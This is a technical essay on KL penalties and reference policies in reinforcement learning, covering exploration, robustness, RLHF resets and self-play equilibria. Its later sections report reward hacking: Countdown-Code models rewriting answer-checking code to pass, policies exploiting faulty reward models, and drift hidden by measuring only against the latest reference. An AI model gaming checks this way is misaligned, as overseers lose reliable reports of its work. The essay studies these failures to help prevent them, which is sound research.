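In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token can often rank first with only a tiny probability. The KL penalty depends on the probabilities, so these rankings don't show how far an untrained network is from uniform. But any differences in the probabilities it gives to actions act as part of the reward. If it gives one action ten times the probability of another, the penalty favours the first by β · log 10, or about 2.3β. The bias may favour a useful action or a dangerous one, and a new random seed may reverse it.

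No published experiment seems to use a frozen untrained network as the reference policy for a KL penalty, so any claim about how well such a reference would work is an inference from the formula and from studies like these.

### Exploration

Randomness is best known for helping an agent explore during learning. An agent that keeps trying different actions is less likely to settle early on a poor one. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes the uniform-reference objective as encouraging the agent to explore while still choosing high-reward actions. The random reference makes the agent try varied actions, but only the reward determines which ones it keeps. The agent will also try harmful actions unless something else rules them out.

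More randomness is not always better, even for learning. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) find in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that entropy bonuses can mislead training on control tasks that need precise, nearly deterministic behaviour.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example of another limit, using the entropy of the states an agent visits instead of its actions. The agent is in one of two possible worlds. One action, TEST, takes it to a state that reveals which world it is in. The other, RANDOM, takes it to either of two states with equal probability and reveals nothing. Always choosing RANDOM maximises the entropy because it spreads the agent's visits most evenly, but the agent never learns which world it is in.

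### Robustness to changes in reward and environment

Random policies can also cope better when something changes after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal and then placed an obstacle in the way. An agent trained by a standard method always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they moved the hole by the amount and direction that hurt each policy most. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both policies failed when it moved further.

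Eysenbach and Levine prove that the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst average reward the policy could get if an adversary altered the reward function within a certain set. They prove a similar lower bound for changes in how the environment responds, but the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original reward and on how unpredictable the next state is. An agent trained on the original reward has no such guarantee for that reward. In their experiments, robustness also required a fairly large entropy coefficient.

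Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, revise the account of reward changes and extend it to any reference policy. If the regulariser is plain entropy, they point out, the adversary can only raise rewards, which is an odd thing to be robust against. Using KL divergence from a uniform policy gives the same optimal policy with a more sensible guarantee. Write Δ(a) for the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a. In each situation the guarantee covers all changes with

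Σ π0(a) · exp( Δ(a)/β ) ≤ 1.

For any such change, the policy's average reward under the altered reward function is at least its original average reward minus the KL penalty.

This guarantee about errors in the reward holds for any reference policy, including a random one. But π0 appears in the condition, so the reference policy determines which errors the guarantee covers. It covers a fall in an action's reward only if the fall is smaller than β · log(1/π0(a)) and rewards rise elsewhere, because the sum already equals 1 when nothing changes. In the three-action example, a uniform reference covers falls of up to 0.27 for each action. The original reference covers a fall of up to 1.15 for C, the action it rarely takes, and only 0.03 for A. A reference policy that seldom takes the dangerous action therefore protects most against the proxy overrating that action, while a uniform one protects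 equally against errors for every action.

In both papers, the entropy term spreads the policy across actions, while the reward determines what counts as doing well. A robot rewarded for breaking things would learn many ways to break them, so an obstacle would be less likely to stop it.

### Keeping away from failure

The most direct safety result concerns agents that have to stay out of certain states. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) combines an entropy bonus with failure states that the designers specify separately. The first example is a grid with a cliff along part of the bottom edge. In one version, a fence removes the moves that lead off the cliff, so an agent at the edge has three actions instead of four, and its entropy there is at most log 3 instead of log 4. An agent rewarded for entropy therefore tends to avoid the edge and positions from which it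 would soon reach the edge. The larger the entropy coefficient (called the temperature), the farther the agent stays from the cliff.

This depends entirely on the fence. Without it, an agent that falls stays at the bottom whichever of the four actions it chooses, but it keeps collecting the entropy bonus. With no other reward and no penalty for falling, the best policy is to choose uniformly everywhere, including at the edge, where the agent has a one in four chance of stepping off.

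The effect also depends on which uniform policy is the reference. If the reference spreads its probability over all four moves, including the one the fence removes, the KL divergence at the edge is at least log 4 − log 3, about 0.29 nats, per step. This pushes the agent away from the cliff, as the entropy bonus does. If the reference is uniform over the three available moves, random behaviour at the edge has zero divergence, and the push disappears.

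Fences are often impractical, because designers may not know in advance which actions lead to failure. Massiani and colleagues show that a large enough penalty on the failure states can replace a fence. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions and a deterministic environment, a penalty above some threshold makes the policy's most probable action safe in every state from which safety is still possible. Because the policy is random, it still has a small probability of taking an unsafe action, which a larger penalty can make as small as the designers like. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature, since a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty. The threshold can also grow exponentially with the number of steps between the point where failure becomes inevitable and the failure itself.

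They then trained agents to balance a pendulum, rewarding them for leaning it towards an angle from which it could not recover and penalizing them if it fell past horizontal. They trained the policies without noise, then tested them by taking each policy's most probable action and adding random torque. When the added torque could reach half the motor's maximum, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 kept the pendulum up in 16% of episodes, and those trained at 0.5 did so in nearly all. For a simulated one-legged hopper, with noise of up to half the control range, the success rate rose from 31% at a temperature of 0.1 to 92% at 0.8. At higher temperatures, however, some hoppers learned to stand still, which was safe, instead of doing the task.

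Massiani and colleagues tested this resistance to noise only in experiments. Their theorems cover the penalty and the effect of the temperature on entropy. Still, the results make a good case that entropy adds a safety margin once someone has marked what counts as failure, which is information the random reference policy does not supply.

### Interpreting a partner's moves

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to help each other play the cards in order. Agents trained by self-play often develop private codes in which a hint means something unrelated to its content, so they fail with any partner who doesn't know the code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a random policy to prevent this.

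At each step, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random, but chooses its own action assuming that everyone will play well from then on. A random player's choice of hint doesn't depend on which cards it can see. The agent therefore learns only what the hint literally shows, for instance that a card is green, so players can't use hints as an arbitrary code.

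Hu and colleagues first tested the method in a two-player game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier and show Bob the pet, or quit for a reward of 1. Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5. Agents trained by self-play used the light as a code. Pairs of these agents from separate training runs scored 10 if their codes happened to match and −10 if they didn't. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner. Agents that treated the partner's *future* moves as random as well quit, because they couldn't expect to win with a random partner.

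In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, off-belief agents averaged 20.9 both with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with SAD, a strong earlier self-play method, averaged 24.0 with copies of themselves but 2.5 with agents from other runs. When paired with a bot trained to imitate human players, off-belief agents averaged 13.6 and SAD agents averaged 0.8.

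The method has no KL penalty towards the random policy, so the agent is not penalized for playing very differently from it. The method also doesn't strictly need randomness, since Hu and colleagues prove that any policy that ignores private information leads to the same kind of play. They chose a uniform policy because it produces varied games, which help to train the model that infers the hidden cards. The benefit is limited to how the agents communicate. Their goal comes from the rules of Hanabi, and agents without private codes could cooperate just as smoothly on a harmful task.

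Hu and colleagues then replaced the random policy with the agent they had just trained, and repeated the process three times. The average score across separate runs rose from 20.9 to 23.8, and the score with the human-imitating bot rose from 13.6 to 16.8. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was a better guide to interpreting a partner than the initial random policy.

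## What does a reference policy trained by reinforcement learning secure?

Reinforcement learning gives a policy habits that a random policy lacks, and a KL penalty towards the trained policy preserves them in the next round of training. Whether this is useful depends on the reward that produced the habits, because the penalty helps to keep exploits of a flawed reward as well as the good effects of a sound one.

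### The old reward still counts

Suppose designers train a policy π1 on a reward r1, with coefficient β1 and reference policy π0. Leaving out the constant Z, and writing ∝ for "proportional to", the optimum is

π1 ∝ π0 · exp( r1/β1 ).

They then train a second policy on a new reward r2, with coefficient β2 and π1 as the reference. Its optimum is proportional to π1 · exp(r2/β2), and substituting the formula for π1 gives

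π2 ∝ π0 · exp( r1/β1 + r2/β2 ).

A single run with π0 as the reference would reach the same optimum with coefficient β2 and the reward r2 + (β2/β1) · r1. Using π1 as the reference therefore amounts to adding the old reward, including its errors, to the new one.

The ratio β2/β1 sets the weight of the old reward, so the old reward counts for more when the second run's penalty is stronger and for almost nothing when it is weak. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests with β1 = 0.1, then trains it on other tasks with β2 = 0.001, the coefficient in *DeepSeek-R1*. At the second optimum, gaining 0.01 of the new reward offsets losing a full point of the old reward.

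The penalty can also be split up without assuming anything about how π1 came about:

−β2 · KL(π‖π1) = −β2 · KL(π‖π0) + β2 · E[ log( π1/π0 ) ].

For an agent that acts over many steps, this means an extra reward of β2 · log( π1(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) whenever it takes action a in situation s. If π1 is the exact optimum for r1 and the environment stays the same, the extra rewards over an episode add up, on average, to β2/β1 times the total reward under r1, minus a constant. If the environment changes, the agent is still rewarded for actions that suited the old one. A robot that learned to turn left to reach its charger still gets extra reward for turning left after someone moves the charger to the right.

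### A sound first reward and a faulty one

In the three-action example, the original reference takes C 1% of the time. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and −1, so C is a harmful exploit. A sound first reward gives C −1, and a faulty one gives it 1. All the rewards are correct for A and B, and both KL coefficients are 0.25. The table shows how often the policy takes C after the second run.

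| Second reward for C | No first run | Sound first reward | Faulty first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 26% | 0.17% | 84% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.003% | 8.6% |
| −1 (sound) | 0.01% | under 0.0001% | 0.17% |

With a well-trained reference (top row), the policy takes the exploit only about once in 580 times, even though the second reward reinforces it. Under the original reference, it takes the exploit one time in four. When the first reward is faulty, the same penalty leaves the exploit rate at 84%.

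In the middle row, the second run gives no reward for C, but after a faulty first run the policy takes C 14 times as often as it would have without that run. A second reward that marks C as harmful removes most of the problem, provided the KL penalty isn't too strong. At β2 = 1, the policy trained against the faulty reference still takes C 9% of the time, compared with 0.35% for one trained against the original. Raising β is the usual response to worries about reward hacking, but here it makes the problem worse.

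### Reference policies that move

In many algorithms, the reference is a recent version of the policy being trained. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of trust-region methods, which limit the divergence between successive policies. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) caps the KL divergence at each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update. The limits exist because the algorithm uses the current policy's behaviour to estimate how to improve it, and the estimate is reliable only for policies close to the current one.

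RLHF usually combines a moving reference with a fixed one. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) explains that clipping around the current policy keeps training stable, while a KL penalty towards the initial model is meant to combat reward hacking. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked the choice of fixed reference.

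A limit on each update does not bound the total drift. Suppose each update may move the policy 0.01 nats from the previous one, and all of that movement goes towards an action that starts with a probability of one in a million. The action's probability can reach 0.0016 after one update, 0.027 after three, and 0.50 after twelve. The twelve steps add up to 0.12 nats, but the final policy is about 6.3 nats from the original. A cap of 0.12 nats measured from the original policy would have kept the action's probability below about 1.4%. Once the action is less rare, making it more common adds little divergence at each step, because the step is measured from the action's new probability. With PPO's 20% limit, the same increase takes about 72 updates.

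This is the worst case, and it requires a reward that keeps favouring the action, as a reward model with a stable error does. Theory also gives little reassurance about long runs. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) bounds its own algorithm's divergence from the supervised model, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of updates.

The same drift occurs in image generators. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that updating the comparison model along with the policy lets the policy drift away from the pretrained model. A KL penalty towards the fixed pretrained model limits this drift, but anchoring too strongly to a weak version of that model can pull the policy towards low-quality images. The paper's method instead anchors the policy to the same pretrained model run with a guidance technique that improves its output.

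### Repeated runs on one reward

Now suppose designers run the penalised training n times on the same reward r, each time taking the last result as the new reference. Each run multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so the result is

πn ∝ π0 · exp( n·r/β ),

which is the optimum of a single run from π0 with coefficient β/n. In the three-action example, with the faulty reward of 0, 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.25, this gives:

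| Runs | Equivalent single β | Probability of C | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 26% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 84% | 0.80 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 98% | 0.11 | 4.45 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 99.7% | 0.01 | 4.58 |

In the fourth run, the policy ends only 0.01 nats from its reference, but both take the exploit almost every time. Someone monitoring only that distance would wrongly conclude that the policy is very safe. To know how far the policy has moved overall, a designer has to keep the original π0 and measure the divergence from it.

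Replacing the reference every 400 steps divided the *DeepSeek-R1* run into 26 stretches. If every stretch had reached its optimum on the same reward, the final policy would have matched that of a single run with a KL coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Real stretches stop short of the optimum, so the figure shows only that replacing the reference weakens the penalty, not by how much.

### Why developers reset the reference

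Developers reset the reference because a fixed one eventually slows learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes eight successive runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the objective and shrink the policy's updates. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored state. Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop on programming problems, while restarting it with a reset allowed further gains. The final model beat its starting point by an average of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

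These resets gave up little protection because the penalty was weak even in the first run. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a reward difference of 1 between two answers multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the higher-reward one by e^10,000. The team kept the penalty because it made training more stable and preserved variety in the model's answers. The team did not measure reward hacking, but in the third run the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, and the team added a penalty for unfinished replies. If nobody had noticed the repetition, a later reset would have made it part of the reference policy.

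*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also updates the reference periodically, so that the policy can move well away from the initial model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) test safety more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts against a learned reward model and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the reference every 200 steps raised the share of summaries that beat the dataset's own from 62.2% to 78.1%. Of the three other models, two gained 8 and 16 points and one stayed about level.

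Ackermann and colleagues also derived the β/n result, and tested it by comparing resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed coefficient matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that lowered β to β/n in round n.

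So two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can differ in how much the policy exploits the reward model before reaching that optimum. Ackermann and colleagues think that continuing to train in each round after the reward levels off moves the policy into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. In their experiments, the reward model was more accurate in such regions. On a broader set of instructions, however, resetting the reference did slightly better than keeping it fixed for one model size and worse for two.

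### Iterated RLHF

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The retrained reward model can correct errors in the previous one, which would persist if developers kept training on the same reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests how much the starting policy matters.

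The experiments trained a 410-million-parameter model for four rounds of 6,000 steps, mostly with eight random seeds per method. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and the proxy reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001. Some runs restarted each round from the supervised model. Others continued from the previous round's policy, with the KL penalty measured from that policy. A third group started each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's parameters and the parameters that policy had started from.

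Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the first reward model and never recovered. Their average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that combined preference data in the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved every round. Averaging the parameters gave steady improvement overall, but the worst seeds did not recover.

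The experiment changed the starting policy and the reference together, and with such a weak penalty the starting policy probably mattered more. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy no longer producing enough different answers, after long optimisation, to learn from a better reward. The formula supports this explanation, because if the first run has driven a good answer's probability close to zero, the second reward has to be very large, or β2 very small, to make that answer likely again.

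This doesn't necessarily contradict Ackermann and colleagues' result, because the penalties were very different and a reset is much safer before the policy has learned an exploit than after. Ackermann and colleagues used coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 with their resets, so each new reference was still fairly close to the last. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, policies moved more than 200 nats from the supervised model and the true reward fell below zero.

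### Do faults pass through the penalty?

The closest test uses a reference with known faults. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network to multiply two numbers between 2 and 9. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. They rigged the answer checker to also accept one wrong answer to each problem, and included some of those wrong answers in the network's supervised training. The resulting policy was right 44% of the time. On average across the problems, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the checker accepted.

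When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, reward training with no KL penalty cut the wrong share to 2.5%. All the problems share the network's parameters, so lowering an answer's probability on the 63 problems where the checker rejected it also lowered it on the one where the checker accepted it. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 prevented this improvement, leaving the wrong share where it had started and accuracy at 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

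When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, training could make it far more common. GRPO raised the share of wrong answers by 66 percentage points, and a strong KL penalty should help in that case. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty is useful only if the reference policy has a better mix of right and wrong answers than training would reach.

Their reference was trained by supervised learning, but the KL penalty depends only on the reference's probabilities, so a reference trained by reinforcement learning to the same probabilities should have the same effect. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model on a new reward, uses as the reference a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and varies the penalty.

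A fault can also become common during reinforcement learning even if the starting policy rarely shows it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the code that checks the answers, which the models could edit. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but some began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning but hardly cheated.

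The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the checking code, while a 3-billion-parameter one that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning changed the puzzle's target number. These results concern the starting policy and are not direct evidence about a KL penalty. But a developer who used the fine-tuned model as a reference could easily miss the problem, because its cheating rate was close to zero.

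A good reference can also keep faults out of the model being trained. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Ordinary training on one dataset produced misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. Increasing the weight on a KL penalty lowered this to 3.6%, but task accuracy fell by 12.3 points. A more targeted method reached 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The penalty worked only because its reference seldom gave misaligned answers. The study used supervised training, so it doesn't show what would happen when a reward favours the fault.

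### A reference policy with a long record

A reference policy trained by reinforcement learning secures the most when designers have tested it at length. If a controller completes a million independent trials without causing a particular accident, its rate of that accident is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If designers then retrain it on a reward between 0 and 1 per trial, the amplification limit keeps the new rate below about one in 6,000 at β = 0.25 and one in 15 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the bound on the rate exceeds 100%, so the trials guarantee nothing about the retrained controller.

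None of this requires the controller to act like a person. If people cause the accident once in a thousand trials, the tested controller is a much better reference for avoiding it than a perfect imitation of them. Designers also don't need to know which parts of the old reward prevented the accident, since the penalty measures departure from the controller's whole behaviour.

The calculation assumes that the new policy is the exact optimum and that it will face the same situations as the tests. The second assumption is harder to guarantee, because a new reward can lead the agent into situations the reference policy almost never encountered, and a million successful trials elsewhere provide little evidence of how the reference policy behaves there. Rare harms also require very long tests, since showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion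 trials without an accident.

A safe reference policy can still be a bad choice if it did its job badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference limits how well the new policy can do on the true reward, while lowering β to loosen that limit lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy reward. For example, a controller that avoided accidents by hardly moving would be a safe reference, but staying close to it would limit how much useful work a new policy could do.

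## What does a self-play reference policy secure?

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can produce a policy that no opponent beats on average. A KL penalty towards that policy preserves much of this protection, whether or not the policy plays like a person. But the protection covers only losses in the game's score, and it doesn't carry over to cooperation with people.

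### Equilibria and exploitability

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The game is zero-sum because the players' winnings always add up to zero. A player who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per game to an opponent who notices. An opponent can't exploit a player who shows heads exactly half the time. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing policy alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

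*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) defines exploitability as the average winnings of a perfect opponent who plays half its games in each role. At zero exploitability, the policies form an equilibrium, and no opponent can average better than a tie across both roles.

A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, which may involve quite different behaviour but all give a player the same average score against perfect play. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match may also sit out for a score of zero. Sitting out always, never or a third of the time is equally safe, as long as that player otherwise shows heads and tails equally often. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, the first player can bluff with the lowest card, the jack, anywhere from never to one time in three. If that player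 adjusts the rest of its play accordingly, it loses an average of 1/18 of the opening stake per hand against perfect play at any of these bluffing rates.

### Learning against a reference that moves

Two copies of an agent that simply learn from each other may never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if one shows heads too often, the other learns to exploit it, so the first switches to tails, and so on. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a broad family of learning rules cycles like this when the equilibrium mixes all the available actions.

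The remedy, later known as Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), subtracts from each player's reward η times the log-ratio of its own probability for an action to the reference policy's. It adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, so the game stays zero-sum. Learning then converges to a single pair of policies. Because the penalty pulls them towards the reference, these policies are usually not an equilibrium of the original game, so the algorithm makes the pair its new reference and repeats the process.

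*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies. Both players start with a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. The table gives the result of the paper's first round, then three more rounds calculated from the same equations.

| Round | Heads, matching player | Heads, other player | Exploitability |
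|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.005 |

The final policies are nothing like the initial reference. Repeatedly resetting the reference can entrench an exploit when the reward is fixed, but in self-play the opponent adapts, so an action stops working once a player overuses it.

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that each round of a closely related method moves the policies strictly closer to equilibrium, provided the algorithm solves every round exactly. The version for neural networks has no such guarantee. The paper also proves that a round leaves the policies unchanged if and only if the reference is already an equilibrium. A KL penalty towards an equilibrium therefore does not distort play in the game that produced it.

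Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, puts the penalty in the policy update instead of the reward. At each step the new policy maximises

E[q] − α · KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πt),

where q is the estimated value of each action, ρ is the reference policy (the "magnet") and πt is the current policy. Here η is the step size. The first penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, and the second keeps each step small. With a small enough step size, the policies converge exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the penalised game. As *NashDreamer* (2026) points out, a fixed uniform magnet leaves some exploitability however long training runs. To remove it, designers can weaken the pull over time or move the magnet.

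In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) show why small steps alone are not enough. They combine an entropy bonus of weight α, which pulls towards the uniform policy, with a KL penalty of weight β on departures from the current policy. For matching pennies, they prove that play near the equilibrium converges if α(α + 2β) is greater than 1, a condition that no value of β satisfies when α is zero. With β = 1, the policies converged at α = 0.5 and oscillated at α = 0.3, as the formula predicts.

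Ota and colleagues then trained agents on five board games, including 9×9 Go and Othello. Removing the entropy bonus worsened performance in all five. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the win rate rose to 75% and then fell. Removing the KL penalty also hurt performance, especially in 9×9 Go. With both terms, the agent reached an average win rate of 50% using a quarter of the simulated moves its strongest competitor needed.

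Agents trained by regularised self-play now beat the best human players at some games without learning from human moves. DeepNash, the R-NaD agent for the hidden-piece board game Stratego, won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert players in 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) regularised strongly early in training and more weakly later. Their agent beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. R-NaD may not be essential, since Rudolph and colleagues found across more than 7,000 training runs that it did no better than well-tuned general-purpose algorithms with an entropy bonus and limited step sizes.

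### The reference chooses among equilibria

When a game has many equilibria, its reward gives no reason to prefer one, so the reference policy can determine which one the players reach. Similarly, when a single agent has two actions that earn equal reward, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies games with a fixed reference and a KL penalty, which have exactly one equilibrium. Such games also model language-model training, with two policies competing to write the reply that people prefer.

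*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared algorithms on 180 randomly generated games. Starting from a uniform reference, R-NaD found the equilibrium with the highest entropy in every game used for the comparison. CFR+, a standard algorithm for solving poker games, reached one with lower entropy in 94% of them.

Leal (2026) tried to choose the equilibrium deliberately in a follow-up, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*. The experiments used Kuhn poker and four smaller games in which one number identifies each equilibrium, plus a game that needs two numbers. All the games were small enough to calculate every equilibrium and the exact exploitability. Leal ran the main experiments with 20 random seeds.

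With a uniform reference, self-play came within 0.006 of the maximum-entropy equilibrium in the four smaller games. In Kuhn poker, the first player bluffed with 18.3% of its jacks, compared with 20.1% at maximum entropy. *The Curvature Shadow*, a companion paper by Leal, treats this gap as a removable artefact.

Leal then set the initial reference to a chosen equilibrium and let the algorithm update the reference as usual, repeating this for nine equilibria in each of the five games. Self-play reached the chosen equilibrium with a mean error of 0.007 and a median exploitability below 0.0001. Frequent resets weakened the effect only a little. With a reset every 10 iterations, initial references with bluffing rates of 3% and 30% led to final rates of 6.9% and 31.8%.

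The policy's starting point might have caused these results, so Leal started the policy at a different equilibrium from the reference. In both cases, the policy ended at the reference's bluffing rate. A policy that started at 5% bluffing with a reference at 30% ended at 30.0%, and one that started at 30% with a reference at 5% ended at 5.0%.

In Wolf and colleagues' iterated RLHF experiments, by contrast, the starting policy probably mattered more because the penalty was so weak. Leal's penalty coefficient was 0.5 in games with small payoffs, and the equilibria had equal value, so the reward did not favor moving away from the reference.

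The selected equilibrium is roughly the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference, though Leal has not proved this. The rule works less well in some cases:

- In one of the five games, requests near the end of the range fell short. A request for 0.32 ended near 0.186, which was still an equilibrium but not the one requested.
- In the game with two numbers, the median error was 0.0005, but six of the 21 targets lay near a boundary and had an average error of 0.139.
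- In Kuhn poker, a reference that merely leaned towards the safer action should have led to a bluffing rate of 2.9%, but the result was 11.5%.

Leal also tested a fixed reference that was not an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, this left exploitability, the sum of what both players could gain by changing policy, between 0.08 and 0.25. For comparison, the first player loses only about 0.056 per hand under perfect play. People rarely play at equilibrium, so a fixed penalty towards human play can also keep an agent exploitable.

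These are toy games, with 2 to 12 decision points and exact calculations instead of sampled play. In larger games, nobody can list the equilibria to check which one training has reached. Even in the small games, Leal found that too large a step size could produce policies that looked converged and were almost unexploitable, but were far from the equilibrium the reference should have selected.

### Protection against opponents

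If designers retrain an equilibrium player on a new reward, limiting its KL divergence from the original policy also limits how much worse it can do against a perfect opponent. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of d nats over a whole game lowers its average payoff by at most √(d/2) times the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. In matching pennies, that gap is 2 points. A policy that shows heads 60% of the time is about 0.02 nats from the equilibrium, so it can lose at most about 0.2 points per game. A perfect opponent can win 0.2 points per game against it.

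A self-play reference can secure worst-case performance even if the new reward is badly wrong, but only if the divergence stays small against every opponent. A penalty during training only covers situations that arise against the training opponents, and a real opponent could steer the game towards rare positions where the policy has changed much more. The protection also depends on the game having two players with opposed interests. With three players, two can combine against the third, and an equilibrium policy is not guaranteed to protect that player.

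The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect a player's worst-case result. The first player's result against a perfect opponent was the same to within about 0.0001 for all the Kuhn poker equilibria that Leal selected. The choice matters only against opponents who make mistakes. For example, one equilibrium may earn the player more against someone who folds too often.

### Conventions with partners

When agents have to cooperate, an equilibrium can fail badly with a new partner. Suppose two people meet in a corridor. Each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. These two outcomes are equally good equilibria, and self-play may reach either.

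Suppose self-play has produced an agent that keeps left 99% of the time, while people keep right 99% of the time. Designers retrain the agent with human partners and a penalty of β = 0.25. Keeping right then earns 0.98 more on average than keeping left, so the optimal policy's odds of keeping right are about 50 times the reference policy's. The table shows the optimal policy for three references.

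| Reference policy | Keeps right before training | Keeps right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1% | 34% |
| Random | 50% | 98% |
| Human-like | 99% | 99.98% |

Here a self-play reference is worse than a random one. Although the reward is correct and the agent trains with people, the penalty preserves a convention that makes the agent fail with them about two-thirds of the time. A much weaker penalty would solve the problem, since at β = 0.1 the agent keeps right more than 99% of the time even with the self-play reference.

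The self-play agents in Hanabi had the same weakness, and a KL penalty towards one of them would help to preserve its private code.

If designers know the human convention, they could try to build it into the reference, as Leal did with bluffing rates. But Leal's experiments cover only zero-sum games, and R-NaD loses its guarantees in most other games. In driving and the negotiation game Diplomacy, researchers have instead tied self-play to records of human behaviour.

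### Harms outside the score

An equilibrium policy protects a player only against losing the game as the designers scored it. For example, an agent might defend a hospital's computers and lose a point for every file an attacker steals. Self-play may teach it to disconnect machines at the first sign of trouble, because the score doesn't count harm to the patients who depend on them. The policy could be unexploitable and still do serious harm. Once that harm counts, the game is no longer zero-sum, and a KL penalty towards this policy makes the habit of disconnecting machines harder to remove.

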